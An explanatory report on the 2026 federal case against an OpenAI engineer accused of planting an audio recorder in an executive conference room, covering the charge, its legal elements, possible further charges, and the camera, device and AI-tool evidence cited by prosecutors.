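# The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room

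## What happened, and who is involved

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port on the back of the room's television, according to the US Department of Justice's press release of 13 October, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that Alfozan had put it there, reported it to the FBI and later fired him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

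Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept speech. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, with three years of supervised release afterwards, according to *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a second press release, from the local US Attorney's Office. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

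Alfozan is out of jail for now. A magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and prosecutors asked the court to revoke it the next day. A hearing on that request was scheduled for 1 p.m. on 3 December and had not yet taken place when KQED published *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* that day. Alfozan has not been tried and is presumed innocent. The court has set jury selection for 20 January 2027.

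### Timeline

Most of the dates up to 13 October come from the Justice Department's release, and the later ones come from press reports. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) covers the detention order, and *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports the prosecutors' claims of late November. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) covers the release order, and KQED covers what followed.

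- July 2025: Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer.
- About 28 September 2026: someone installed the recorder, by OpenAI's estimate. Prosecutors allege that it was Alfozan.
- 30 September 2026: OpenAI staff found the recorder.
- 5 October 2026: a camera filmed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television, according to the complaint.
- 9 October 2026: OpenAI fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him.
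- 13 October 2026: the court unsealed the charge, and Alfozan made his first appearance.
- 19 October 2026: Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held until trial.
- 6 November 2026: Alfozan pleaded not guilty.
- 23 November 2026: prosecutors filed their account of the audio files, which they say they found on his computer and online storage.
- 24 November 2026: Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond.
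- 25 November 2026: prosecutors moved to revoke the release.
- 3 December 2026: date of the hearing on that motion.
- 20 January 2027: jury selection is due to begin.

The date of 28 September is OpenAI's own finding and is less certain than the dates around it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the room had no camera at the time. No footage from inside it can therefore show who installed the recorder or when.

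Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it worked with the FBI on when to dismiss Alfozan so as not to disrupt the investigation. In that period the company also restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. Forlini gives no dates for these steps. Forlini treats his entry into the room on 5 October as a further breakdown in security, which may be right, but OpenAI had added a camera to the room by then and may have been waiting to see who came back.

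### The people and institutions

Alfozan is 35. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016 and the University of California, Berkeley in 2025, and worked at Meta for five years, according to Forlini. Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* also lists an employer called Nash. Much of this comes from his own online profiles. He called himself an engineering lead on LinkedIn and gave his team on X as OpenAI's "Agents Platform" (agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that he is also a venture partner at a Saudi venture capital firm, which is usually a part-time role finding and assessing investments. He reportedly holds a green card, which would make him a lawful permanent resident of the United States, but the FBI did not specify his status when it announced the arrest.

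As an employee, Alfozan had reason to be in the building, but prosecutors allege that he had no authority to enter the executive conference room or join meetings there. According to the complaint, executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, dealings with government and commercial relationships.

OpenAI appears in the complaint only as "Company 1", but the Justice Department named it in the title of a press release on the day the court unsealed the charge, and OpenAI confirmed the story in a statement. OpenAI is the alleged victim and was Alfozan's employer. Its staff also did the first investigating. They found the recorder, estimated when it was put there and identified a suspect, with help from OpenAI's own AI models. In the statement, which ABC News carried, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights,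 source code or customer data. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so their theft would be about the worst outcome of a breach for an AI company. The statement covers only what OpenAI had found by 13 October.

The FBI, which handles both federal crime and counterintelligence inside the United States, arrested Alfozan and was still investigating in October. The prosecutors work for the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the branch of the Justice Department that brings federal cases in San Francisco and the surrounding region. Its head, Craig Missakian, gave the case to the office's National Security, Cyber and Special Prosecutions Section.

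Officials described the arrest in national-security terms from the first day. Missakian spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". As Bot Mutiny pointed out, prosecutors did not allege in the October release that any government was involved. The only charge is for eavesdropping, which does not require a theft or a foreign sponsor.

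Alex Tse, who has made the bail rulings, is a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles early steps such as first appearances and custody. Al-Monitor called him a district judge in a story from the news agency AFP. The difference matters here because a district judge can review and reverse a magistrate judge's custody decision.

Two defence lawyers have spoken for Alfozan. William Pernik answered the press in the days after the arrest and asked the public to withhold judgment. David Rizk entered the not-guilty plea in November and filed the motion that led Tse to free Alfozan on bond. After that ruling, Rizk said the defence looked forward "to defending the case".

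### How a federal case moves from complaint to trial

A federal case often begins with a criminal complaint, a sworn statement of facts that can support an arrest and a first charge. An investigating agent normally signs it. On the standard form, such as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in an unrelated case, the signer swears before a judge that the facts are "true to the best of my knowledge and belief". The judge decides only whether those facts amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The agent may rely on hearsay, such as what a company's security staff told the FBI, and the defence is not present to question it.

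After an arrest, the defendant appears before a magistrate judge, who explains the charge and considers bail. Alfozan was arrested on Friday 9 October and appeared on Tuesday 13 October, after a holiday weekend. In a bail hearing, the judge considers whether the defendant will return to court and whether he is a danger to anyone. Tse can therefore order Alfozan held in October and freed in November without deciding at either point whether he planted the recorder.

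Before a felony case can go to trial, the Constitution requires prosecutors to replace the complaint with an indictment, a formal charge from a grand jury, unless the defendant waives that right. A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret and normally hear only the prosecutors' evidence. Twelve votes are enough to indict. Prosecutors ordinarily have 30 days from the arrest to obtain an indictment. 凤凰网's report of the plea gives no date for one, but a defendant cannot plead to a felony count until a formal charge exists, so prosecutors must have had a formal charge by 6 November, 28 days after the arrest.

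The plea comes at a hearing called the arraignment. A plea of not guilty requires the government to prove every part of the offence, but it is not the defendant's account of what happened. Prosecutors then hand over evidence to the defence, a process called discovery, and either side can ask the judge to rule on what the jury may hear. Most federal defendants plead guilty before a trial starts, so the case may never go to trial, even though a date is set for January.

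Jury selection on 20 January would still be early, coming 75 days after the plea. Federal law requires a trial within 70 days of the indictment or the first court appearance, whichever is later, not counting time a judge spends considering motions. The date puts some pressure on prosecutors, who complained when opposing Alfozan's release that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", as Bot Mutiny quoted them from CNBC. If the investigation is still going, they have about seven weeks from the 3 December hearing to finish the evidence they want this jury to see, unless the court moves the date.

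To convict Alfozan at trial, all twelve jurors must agree that the government has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the probable cause required for the complaint and the indictment. He is presumed innocent, so the prosecution bears the whole burden of proof. He need not testify or call a witness, and the jury may not hold his silence against him or count the indictment as evidence.

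### Whose account the public has

These rules also explain why most of the public account comes from prosecutors. They had to set out facts under oath to get Alfozan arrested, and more facts to argue for keeping him in jail, and the court made those filings public. The grand jury sits in secret, and prosecutors give discovery material to the defence lawyers, not to newspapers. The defence has had no duty to set out its own account, and its lawyers have good reason to withhold their client's version until they have seen the government's evidence.

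OpenAI's statement is the other main source, but OpenAI has an interest in showing that it caught the problem and lost nothing of value. Forlini observed that the company was also using the episode to advertise what its models can do against this kind of threat. The statement may still be true, but it has not yet been tested through cross-examination or by the defence's own experts.

The number of news reports can make the evidence look better confirmed than it is. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) retells a WIRED story that drew on a court filing. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) is an AFP story that credits the Times for the terms of the bond. Four outlets that report the same allegation may all rely on one document that prosecutors wrote.

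Details also change from one outlet to the next. The headline on Moon's article calls Alfozan the employee "who secretly recorded meetings" and applies "allegedly" only to his Saudi ties, although he has pleaded not guilty to the recording. A photo caption in KQED's report describes the footage of 5 October as showing him planting a recorder, but the complaint alleges that he looked behind the television, five days after OpenAI's staff had found the recorder there.

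The defence has said little publicly in response. One of Alfozan's lawyers told the press that he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). Pernik told the BBC, in remarks that Bot Mutiny relayed, that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" and that the defence would investigate what had happened, "who was responsible and any possible reasons why". This left open the possibility that somebody else planted the recorder, though Pernik did not say so. Rizk's release motion instead challenged the prosecutors' larger theory. According to CNBC, he wrote that they had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Neither lawyer has publicly offered another explanation of how the recorder got behind the television.

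## What the charge requires, and the charges not brought

Alfozan faces one charge under the Wiretap Act, a 1968 law that covers both police wiretaps and private eavesdropping. Bot Mutiny's summary of the US Attorney's release cites 18 U.S.C. 2511(1)(b). That provision makes it a crime to intentionally use, or try to use, a device to intercept an oral communication, if the act has a link to interstate commerce or some other federal interest. Prosecutors do not have to show that the conversations held valuable secrets or that a foreign government wanted them. They would need proof of that kind for the more serious charges officials have hinted at, but no report up to 3 December says they have filed such charges.

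### The elements of the eavesdropping offence

The act has to be intentional. Someone who accidentally leaves a phone recording in a meeting room has committed no crime under this section. Congress changed "willfully" in the original law to "intentionally" in 1986 so that prosecutors would not have to prove a bad motive. That helps them here because it is unclear what Alfozan planned to do with the recordings, according to a BBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny. A jury could convict him without knowing his motive, although jurors often want one and the defence could point to its absence.

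Section 2510 defines a "device" as almost anything that can pick up speech, except hearing aids and telephones in ordinary use. A hidden microphone clearly fits that definition.

Section 2510 defines "oral communication" more narrowly than everyday English does. The speaker must expect that nobody is intercepting the words, and the circumstances must justify that expectation. Talk across a crowded café usually fails the second requirement. A meeting in an executive conference room should meet both, and the federal appeals court that covers California has protected less private settings. In *United States v. McIntyre* (1978), it held that an assistant police chief could expect privacy in his office even with the door open, because a business office "need not be sealed" to be private. The defence could still ask who came and went during a particular meeting, and whether people outside could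 hear it.

Congress included the link to interstate commerce because it doubted in 1968 that it had the power to ban every private bug in the country. It therefore limited this subsection to matters that federal law could clearly reach. Prosecutors can meet the requirement by showing that the device was used on the premises of a business whose operations affect interstate commerce. OpenAI sells its products around the world, so this is unlikely to be a serious dispute.

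Prosecutors must also prove that Alfozan was the person who hid the microphone behind the boardroom television. The defence has more room to contest this than whether the microphone was an eavesdropping device, which needs little argument.

### Why the word "endeavoring" matters

Interception means acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. The same appeals court explained in *Noel v. Hall* (2009) that this happens when the device captures the words, whether or not anyone later listens to them. But the government can win this case without proving that the device captured any words, because the Justice Department describes the charge as "using or endeavoring to use" a device, and "endeavoring" covers a failed attempt.

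The Supreme Court read "endeavor" broadly in *United States v. Russell* (1921), a jury-tampering case. It held that the word covers any effort to bring about the forbidden result and avoids the technical arguments about the legal meaning of "attempt". Under that reading, a person who hides a working recorder to capture private conversations is guilty even if the memory card is faulty or the executives meet somewhere else that week.

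According to the Justice Department, OpenAI determined that the recorder's contents were encrypted. Prosecutors can prove this charge without decrypting them, but they must prove purpose. That is harder if the recording failed or cannot be read, because they must then use other evidence to show that whoever installed the device meant to capture conversations. Much of the alleged evidence from AI systems is relevant to that intent.

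### The consent exception, in two cases

Federal law lets a person record a private conversation if he is a party to it, or if one of the parties agreed beforehand. Lawyers call this one-party consent. This rule does not apply if the person records in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as fraud or invasion of privacy.

If an engineer attends a product meeting and secretly records it on his phone because he has a bad memory, he does not break the Wiretap Act. He is a party to the conversation, so his own consent is enough. He may well have broken company policy, and OpenAI could fire him for it. If he recorded the same meeting to sell its contents to a competitor, the consent exception would not apply, because he would be recording in order to commit another crime. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about an undercover journalist's hidden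 camera, the appeals court held that the test is how the person intends to use the recording, and that it is not enough for the act of recording to break some other law.

An engineer who leaves a recorder in a room he may not enter and goes back to his desk is not a party to anything it picks up. Unless someone at the meeting agreed to the recording in advance, the exception does not protect him, whatever his purpose. Prosecutors allege that this is what happened. Their claim that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings matters mainly because it helps show that he was not a party to the conversations. Trespass is not an element of the offence, so a chief executive who bugged his own boardroom and stayed away would be in the same legal position. Someone who attended the first half of a meeting and left a device running after he walked out would have a defence for the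 first half only.

The distinction could matter for the audio files. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors describe dozens of recordings made at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", while OpenAI says the recorder was installed on about 28 September. Some of the files may therefore have come from another device or from meetings that Alfozan attended. The federal exception would cover recordings of meetings he attended unless prosecutors proved a criminal or tortious purpose.

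California law is stricter because section 632 of the state's penal code requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so the forgetful engineer with the phone would be committing a state crime. The punishment is a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, or time in jail or prison. Alfozan is charged under federal law, and the reporting mentions no state charge.

### The formal charge and the plea

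Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to interception of oral communications, which 凤凰网 describes as the only count. The complaint alleged the same offence, so the formal charge that replaced it, most likely an indictment, added no further offences.

News reports give neither the date nor the text of that charge, so it is unclear whether it repeats the phrase "using or endeavoring to use". It probably includes both alternatives, because federal prosecutors usually join such alternatives with "and" in a single count and then need to prove only one of them at trial.

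凤凰网 gave 17 November as the date of the next hearing. Constantin reported the January trial date the following morning, so the judge probably set it at that hearing.

### What prosecutors would have to add

Three other federal laws fit the suspicions officials have voiced about Alfozan. All three carry longer maximum sentences than the Wiretap Act, and each requires prosecutors to prove something the present charge does not.

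| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for an individual | Reported status, 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept oral communications (section 2511) | Intentional use of a device, or an effort at it; speech with a justified expectation of privacy; a link to commerce | 5 years, $250,000 | Charged; not-guilty plea |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without authority; intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically; intent or knowledge that the owner would suffer; a link to commerce | 10 years, $250,000 | No charge reported |
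| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without authority; intent or knowledge that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years, $5 million | No charge reported |
| Acting as a foreign government's agent without notice (section 951) | An agreement to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control; action on that agreement; no prior notice to the Attorney General | 10 years, $250,000 | No charge reported |

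A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Spoken information can qualify, such as a research result that an executive explains aloud, but much of what people say in meetings does not. Prosecutors would have to identify particular pieces of information and show that each was valuable and protected. The restricted room would count as a protective step. OpenAI would have to help prosecutors make this case, perhaps by disclosing more about its research than it would like.

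Prosecutors have so far worded this point carefully, saying that many of the recordings involve discussions of "what may be trade secrets", a phrase Bot Mutiny took from CNBC. That wording is enough in a bail dispute, but to convict Alfozan of trade secret theft, a jury would have to find that particular information was a trade secret, or at least that he had tried to steal one.

Attempted theft is easier to prove. Both trade secret laws punish it, and in *United States v. Hsu* (1998) a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that prosecutors in an attempt case need not prove that the information was a trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. Prosecutors in Alfozan's district, the Northern District of California, have used attempt charges. The indictment in *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (2026) has twelve counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets,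 one of conspiracy and one of obstruction.

Prosecutors can leave motive unexplained under the Wiretap Act, but it is an element of trade secret theft under section 1832. An engineer who bugged an executive room to hear about layoffs because he feared for his job would be guilty of eavesdropping but probably not of trade secret theft. If he wanted the company's research plans to get a better position elsewhere, section 1832 could apply, because the person who benefits can be the thief himself.

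Economic espionage requires a foreign motive instead of a commercial one. The benefit to the foreign government does not have to be economic, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner would be harmed. A Saudi company would count as the beneficiary only if the Saudi state substantially owned, controlled or sponsored it, or if it acted as the state's agent.

Unlike both trade secret laws, Section 951 does not require a secret. The crime is agreeing to gather information under a foreign government's direction and not notifying the Attorney General, even if that information is openly available. Prosecutors in San Francisco have used the law before in a case involving Saudi Arabia, *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020). Alfozan's reported green card would not exempt him. One of the two defendants in the US Department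 of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* was a lawful permanent resident.

The difficulty for prosecutors is proving an agreement with the foreign government. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), which concerned lobbying that allegedly served Turkey, a federal appeals court in Virginia held that a person becomes an agent only if the government directs or controls him and he agrees to that. Acting in parallel with the government's interests is not enough. Friendly messages with a foreign official, or a job offer, would be evidence of contact and perhaps of motive, but prosecutors would still have to show that the government gave him instructions and that he accepted them.

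The release motion refers to "speculation" that Alfozan was an "unregistered foreign agent", according to Bot Mutiny. The registration requirement comes from the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which deals mostly with lobbying and publicity. Section 951, a separate law, requires notice to the Attorney General and better fits what officials seem to suspect, though lawyers and reporters often conflate the two.

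Less dramatic charges are also possible. Section 2511 separately forbids disclosing or using the contents of a communication that one knows came from an illegal interception. Section 2512 forbids building or possessing a device designed mainly for secret eavesdropping, if it or its parts have moved in interstate commerce. Each carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors could probably support a Section 2512 charge with the evidence they already claim to have, including the second recorder, and they would not have to say anything about Saudi Arabia.

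### Whether more charges are likely

In the detention memo, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges" and that his conduct could pose a "danger" to national security, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The prospect of further charges is relevant to detention because a defendant who expects a longer sentence has more reason to flee.

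Six days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was considering economic espionage and trade secret charges. According to the Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*, a law enforcement official told the Journal that investigators were examining whether Alfozan gathered information to offer to the Saudi government without having been recruited. Section 951 would probably not cover that conduct, because he would have made no agreement with the Saudi government. Section 1831 could, if he took or tried to take trade secrets and meant the Saudi state to benefit. The report also said that the inquiry might lead to no further charges, and Pernik said he had received no indication of any.

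The defence has treated the delay as a sign of weakness. But its release motion, which cited the lack of new evidence, dates from mid-November, before prosecutors filed their account of the audio files on 23 November. If that account is accurate, it strengthens the trade secret theory. It gives less support to a foreign agent charge, because the recording of an OpenAI meeting cannot by itself show who asked for the recording.

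The lack of an economic espionage charge so far is weak evidence either way. Justice Department policy requires senior officials in Washington to approve such charges, and they often come late. In March 2024 the department announced the indictment of Ding, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets, and prosecutors added economic espionage charges eleven months later. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors could ask the grand jury for a superseding indictment, which replaces the existing one and can contain new counts. Doing so shortly before 20 January would probably delay the trial, since the defence would need time to respond.

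Prosecutors could also try the eavesdropping count first and bring the other charges later. They generally have five years from a federal offence to charge it. The Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence, but courts treat two crimes as different offences when each has an element the other lacks. Eavesdropping and trade secret theft pass that test. An acquittal in January could still give Alfozan some protection. If it was clear that the jury acquitted him because it doubted he planted the recorder, the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashe v. Swenson* (1970) would prevent prosecutors from arguing to a second jury that he did.

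The trade secret theory could affect Alfozan's sentence even if prosecutors never charge it. The maximum sentence is five years, but the advisory federal sentencing guidelines for this offence start at roughly four to ten months for a first offender, before adjustments. They recommend more if the eavesdropper wanted commercial advantage. If his purpose was to help commit another crime, they direct the judge to use the guideline for attempting that crime if it is higher. After a conviction, prosecutors could therefore argue to the judge that Alfozan was after trade secrets, and they would only have to show that this was more likely than not.

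## The recorder and the camera footage

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put the recorder behind the television, but no reported footage shows anyone doing so. Their physical evidence is circumstantial. Cameras placed him near the room in September, a new camera filmed him looking behind the television after the recorder was gone, and security staff found a similar device in his bag. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of this evidence and quotes the affidavit, the FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the complaint.

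### The conference room

According to the affidavit, OpenAI typically used the room for internal leadership meetings and "external briefings with government officials and business counterparts". Only executives and their assistants could reserve it.

Gioino writes that Alfozan allegedly chose this room because confidential discussions were held there. The Justice Department's release describes those discussions in almost the same words but doesn't say they were why he chose the room, so Gioino may have inferred the motive from the affidavit.

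An employee who cannot book a room may still be able to open its door. Alfozan allegedly walked in on 5 October, so either the door was unlocked or he could unlock it. No report mentions a badge record. If the door has a badge reader, its log for late September would be better evidence of who went in than anything prosecutors have described so far. If the door has no lock, many OpenAI employees could have entered.

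### The device

OpenAI told Forlini that its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches the company's offices for bugs, found the recorder during a sweep of the room. It is not clear whether the sweep was routine or something had prompted it. If the previous sweep found nothing, knowing its date would help show how long the recorder could have been there.

The recorder was plugged into a USB port on the back of the television and wrapped in toilet paper. It was about the size of a thumb, had a microphone, and could connect to a camera, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters story. No report says a camera was attached.

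A recorder powered by a television's USB port needs no battery and can run as long as the port supplies power. Some televisions cut that power when they are switched off, and no report says whether this one did. USB ports can usually carry data too, and a television may list a device that exchanges data in its menus, where someone setting up a meeting could notice it. Prosecutors cite a chatbot prompt, from an account linked to Alfozan's wife, about making the USB output "power-only". That would fit an effort to keep the recorder out of the television's settings, but prosecutors have not publicly explained the prompt that way or described what the television displayed.

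OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated" and told Forlini that it had advanced encryption, audio monitoring and a way of transferring data that was designed to evade monitoring. But the complaint identifies the hardware as an off-the-shelf circuit board that its maker sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. The descriptions are compatible because the board is a tiny general-purpose computer, and most of the features OpenAI listed would come from added software. OpenAI does have an interest in calling the device sophisticated, because catching such a device reflects better on its security team.

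The software matters more to the case than the price. If OpenAI's description is right, somebody prepared this device for secret recording, which would be strong evidence of intent. It would be much weaker evidence of who did it, because OpenAI employs many engineers who could have done the work.

### What was on the memory card

Investigators have not publicly identified any conversation that the recorder captured. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the recorder's memory card, a complete duplicate that examiners can study without altering the original. The FBI agent wrote that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted", according to Gioino.

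The Justice Department's release states that the card's contents were encrypted, while the affidavit says only that they "may have been". Encryption would suggest a guilty purpose, because it would mean somebody tried to stop others from reading the files. But a damaged card, deleted files or faulty recording software could also leave an examiner with nothing readable. Prosecutors do not need the files to prove the charge, but they should be careful about telling a jury that the card was encrypted unless they can show it.

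The recorder may also have had little to capture. If OpenAI's estimate of 28 September is right, it was in place for about two days. A photo caption in ABC News' story shows that OpenAI held DevDay, its conference for software developers, elsewhere in San Francisco on 29 September, and some executives probably attended. The company's calendars should show which meetings were held in the room on those days. The audio files that prosecutors described in November are separate evidence and do not show what was on the recorder's card.

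OpenAI, the alleged victim, did the examination that the affidavit describes. The result may still be right, but the defence will probably want its own expert to examine the original card. It can also ask who handled the recorder before the FBI received it and whether anyone switched it on or changed its contents.

### Where the cameras placed Alfozan in September

Gioino reports that somebody compiled the recorder's firmware, the software that runs it, on 28 September. Compiling converts a programmer's code into a form the device can run. The date helps prosecutors narrow down when somebody put the recorder behind the television. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September, so somebody probably installed it between 28 and 30 September. It could have been there earlier if somebody updated the firmware wirelessly after installing it, or if the clock on the computer used to compile the firmware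 was wrong.

The conference room had no camera at that time, but cameras elsewhere in the office placed Alfozan near it from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September, the day the recorder's firmware was compiled. He therefore had an opportunity to install the recorder that day. The hour of compilation would strengthen or weaken this evidence, but press reports give only the date. If the firmware was compiled at 9 p.m., for example, Alfozan could not have installed the finished recorder that afternoon.

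The defence could also ask how OpenAI arrived at the date of 28 September. If OpenAI based its estimate partly on the footage of Alfozan, his presence that day does not independently confirm the date. The firmware provides a separate basis for the estimate.

Reports differ on how often the cameras recorded him. ABC News says he was near the room on "a half-dozen occasions" in September, while Gioino says ten different days. The Justice Department's release says only "multiple dates". The ABC figure may cover a narrower set of sightings, or one of the reports may be wrong.

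Even ten days, about half the working days that month, would mean little without information about where Alfozan normally worked. An engineer with a desk on the same floor might pass the room every day and spend four hours near it on an ordinary afternoon. The pattern would be much more suspicious if he worked in another building. Prosecutors could strengthen this evidence by comparing his movements in September with those in earlier months, or with his colleagues'.

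The complaint reportedly places him only "near" the room in September. If a camera had filmed him going through the door on 28 September, the agent would almost certainly have said so. The cameras may not have covered the door, but if they did, the defence will want to know who else entered the room before the sweep.

### The footage of 5 October

The camera that OpenAI added to the room filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20:47 p.m. on 5 October, according to the complaint. The recorder was no longer there. The image that prosecutors released was taken from behind the television, so OpenAI had apparently aimed the camera to film anyone who checked there.

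KQED's mistaken caption about "planting" and the caption on Gioino's article both go beyond what the image shows. The latter says the man was "attempting to retrieve" the recorder, which is a reasonable guess about his purpose. The Jerusalem Post's caption is more accurate, describing a man looking behind a television where a recording device "had been placed".

This is probably the strongest camera evidence against him. Alfozan allegedly had no business in the room, yet he went in and looked in the one place where the recorder had been. The obvious explanation is that he knew about the recorder. It would be quite a coincidence if he was only looking for a cable or a port. He could also have heard that security had found a bug there and gone to look out of curiosity, but the defence would need to show that the news had spread, and OpenAI had good reason to keep it quiet.

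The full video could help either side. The man would look guiltier if he walked straight to the television and reached for the right port than if he spent several minutes checking cables around the room. The published image is not enough to tell which happened.

Alfozan could also have known about the recorder without installing it. Another person could have planted it and told him, or asked him to collect it. That would not necessarily clear him, since helping someone else commit the offence is also a federal crime, but this account differs from the one prosecutors have given.

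### The bag and the second recorder

On the same day, Alfozan allegedly left a bag unattended in a printer room. OpenAI security opened it and found his wallet, his identification and the second recorder, which Gioino says was built on a board from the same maker. Security removed and kept the board. Alfozan told the company he had lost the bag and collected it from lost and found around noon the next day.

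He then sent a written message saying that a credit card, about $500 in cash, AirPods, a headphone, sunglasses and a power bank had been stolen. He did not list the second recorder. Prosecutors could argue that he noticed it was missing and didn't mention it because he knew what it was. But he might not have bothered to report a $14 part alongside $500 in cash, or might not have known it was in the bag.

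The message could also help the defence because, if the cash and other items really were stolen, somebody else went through the bag and could have put something in it. Prosecutors can answer this with security's inventory of the bag and any footage of the printer room. It would also help to know how long the bag was there before security opened it.

The wallet and identification leave little doubt that the bag was his. The circuit board in it is significant because it reportedly resembled the device in the conference room. Owning a cheap board would not otherwise be suspicious for an engineer, since hobbyists use them for many projects. The Jerusalem Post calls it a "similar customized device", which suggests that the two shared more than a manufacturer. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) calls the devices identical, but according to Bot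 Mutiny's summary, the complaint describes them only as similar.

OpenAI says it has evidence that the employee intended to place more recorders in sensitive parts of its offices. A second device in his bag would fit that claim, but it would not show where he meant to put it or whether it worked.

Information Age also says that the FBI searched the bag, while Gioino and Bot Mutiny both say OpenAI security did. The difference could matter in court because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and by private parties acting for it, but not searches a company makes on its own initiative. OpenAI worked with the FBI before the arrest. If agents had asked security to look in the bag, the defence could argue that the search needed a warrant and ask the judge to exclude the second recorder. That argument would be harder to win if OpenAI's rules allowed bag searches, or if security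 opened the bag only to find its owner.

### Evidence that could settle who planted it

No report up to 3 December describes fingerprints or DNA from the recorder or the toilet paper, or a record of Alfozan buying either board. Nor is there any report that investigators have since decrypted the memory card. This does not mean that the tests failed, because the complaint needed only probable cause and the agent did not have to wait for laboratory results.

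Comparing the two recorders may be more useful than fingerprint evidence. If both carried the same custom firmware or encryption key, it would be hard to explain as a coincidence that one was in Alfozan's bag and the other behind the television. Investigators could also look for the firmware's source code on his computer. According to Lacsina, in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, some of the chatbot queries mentioned technical identifiers associated with the recorder in the conference room. If that is right, the queries may link the recorder to the chatbot account more directly than any of the footage does.

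The defence has not publicly answered the allegations about the footage or the bag, and the part of Rizk's release motion that Bot Mutiny quotes does not mention them.

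## Evidence from AI systems

OpenAI says its own models helped it trace the recorder to Alfozan, and prosecutors quote questions that he allegedly typed into AI tools in the weeks around its installation. The questions matter far more for the trial, because a jury may never hear about the models' role in tracing the recorder.

### What OpenAI says its models did

OpenAI has publicly described its use of AI in the investigation in one sentence. In a statement carried by ABC News, a spokesperson said that the company used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this led it to an employee who had planted the device a few days earlier.

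The sentence doesn't make clear whether a model picked out Alfozan or staff did so after a model helped them examine the recorder. "Where it had come from" could mean the manufacturer, the computer on which somebody compiled the firmware, or the person who put the recorder behind the television. No report up to 3 December names the model, and neither OpenAI nor the prosecutors have publicly disclosed its inputs or outputs.

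A model could have identified the circuit board from a photograph, though anyone with a search engine could probably have done the same. It could have worked out what the firmware did and when it was compiled, given a copy. It could also have used badge records, network logs or hours of corridor video to narrow down who had been near the room. All of this is guesswork about what OpenAI did.

*Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found* (Pandey, 2026) quotes a further part of the statement that reads more like advertising and describes the case as "an example of how AI can help address these sophisticated security threats".

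In the complaint, as reported, the FBI agent relies on camera footage, the bag, the firmware's compilation date and the logs of two AI tools, not on a model's opinion. A person can check all of this evidence, though a model may have found some of it first. For instance, if a model read the compilation date from the firmware, a human examiner can open the same file and check the date.

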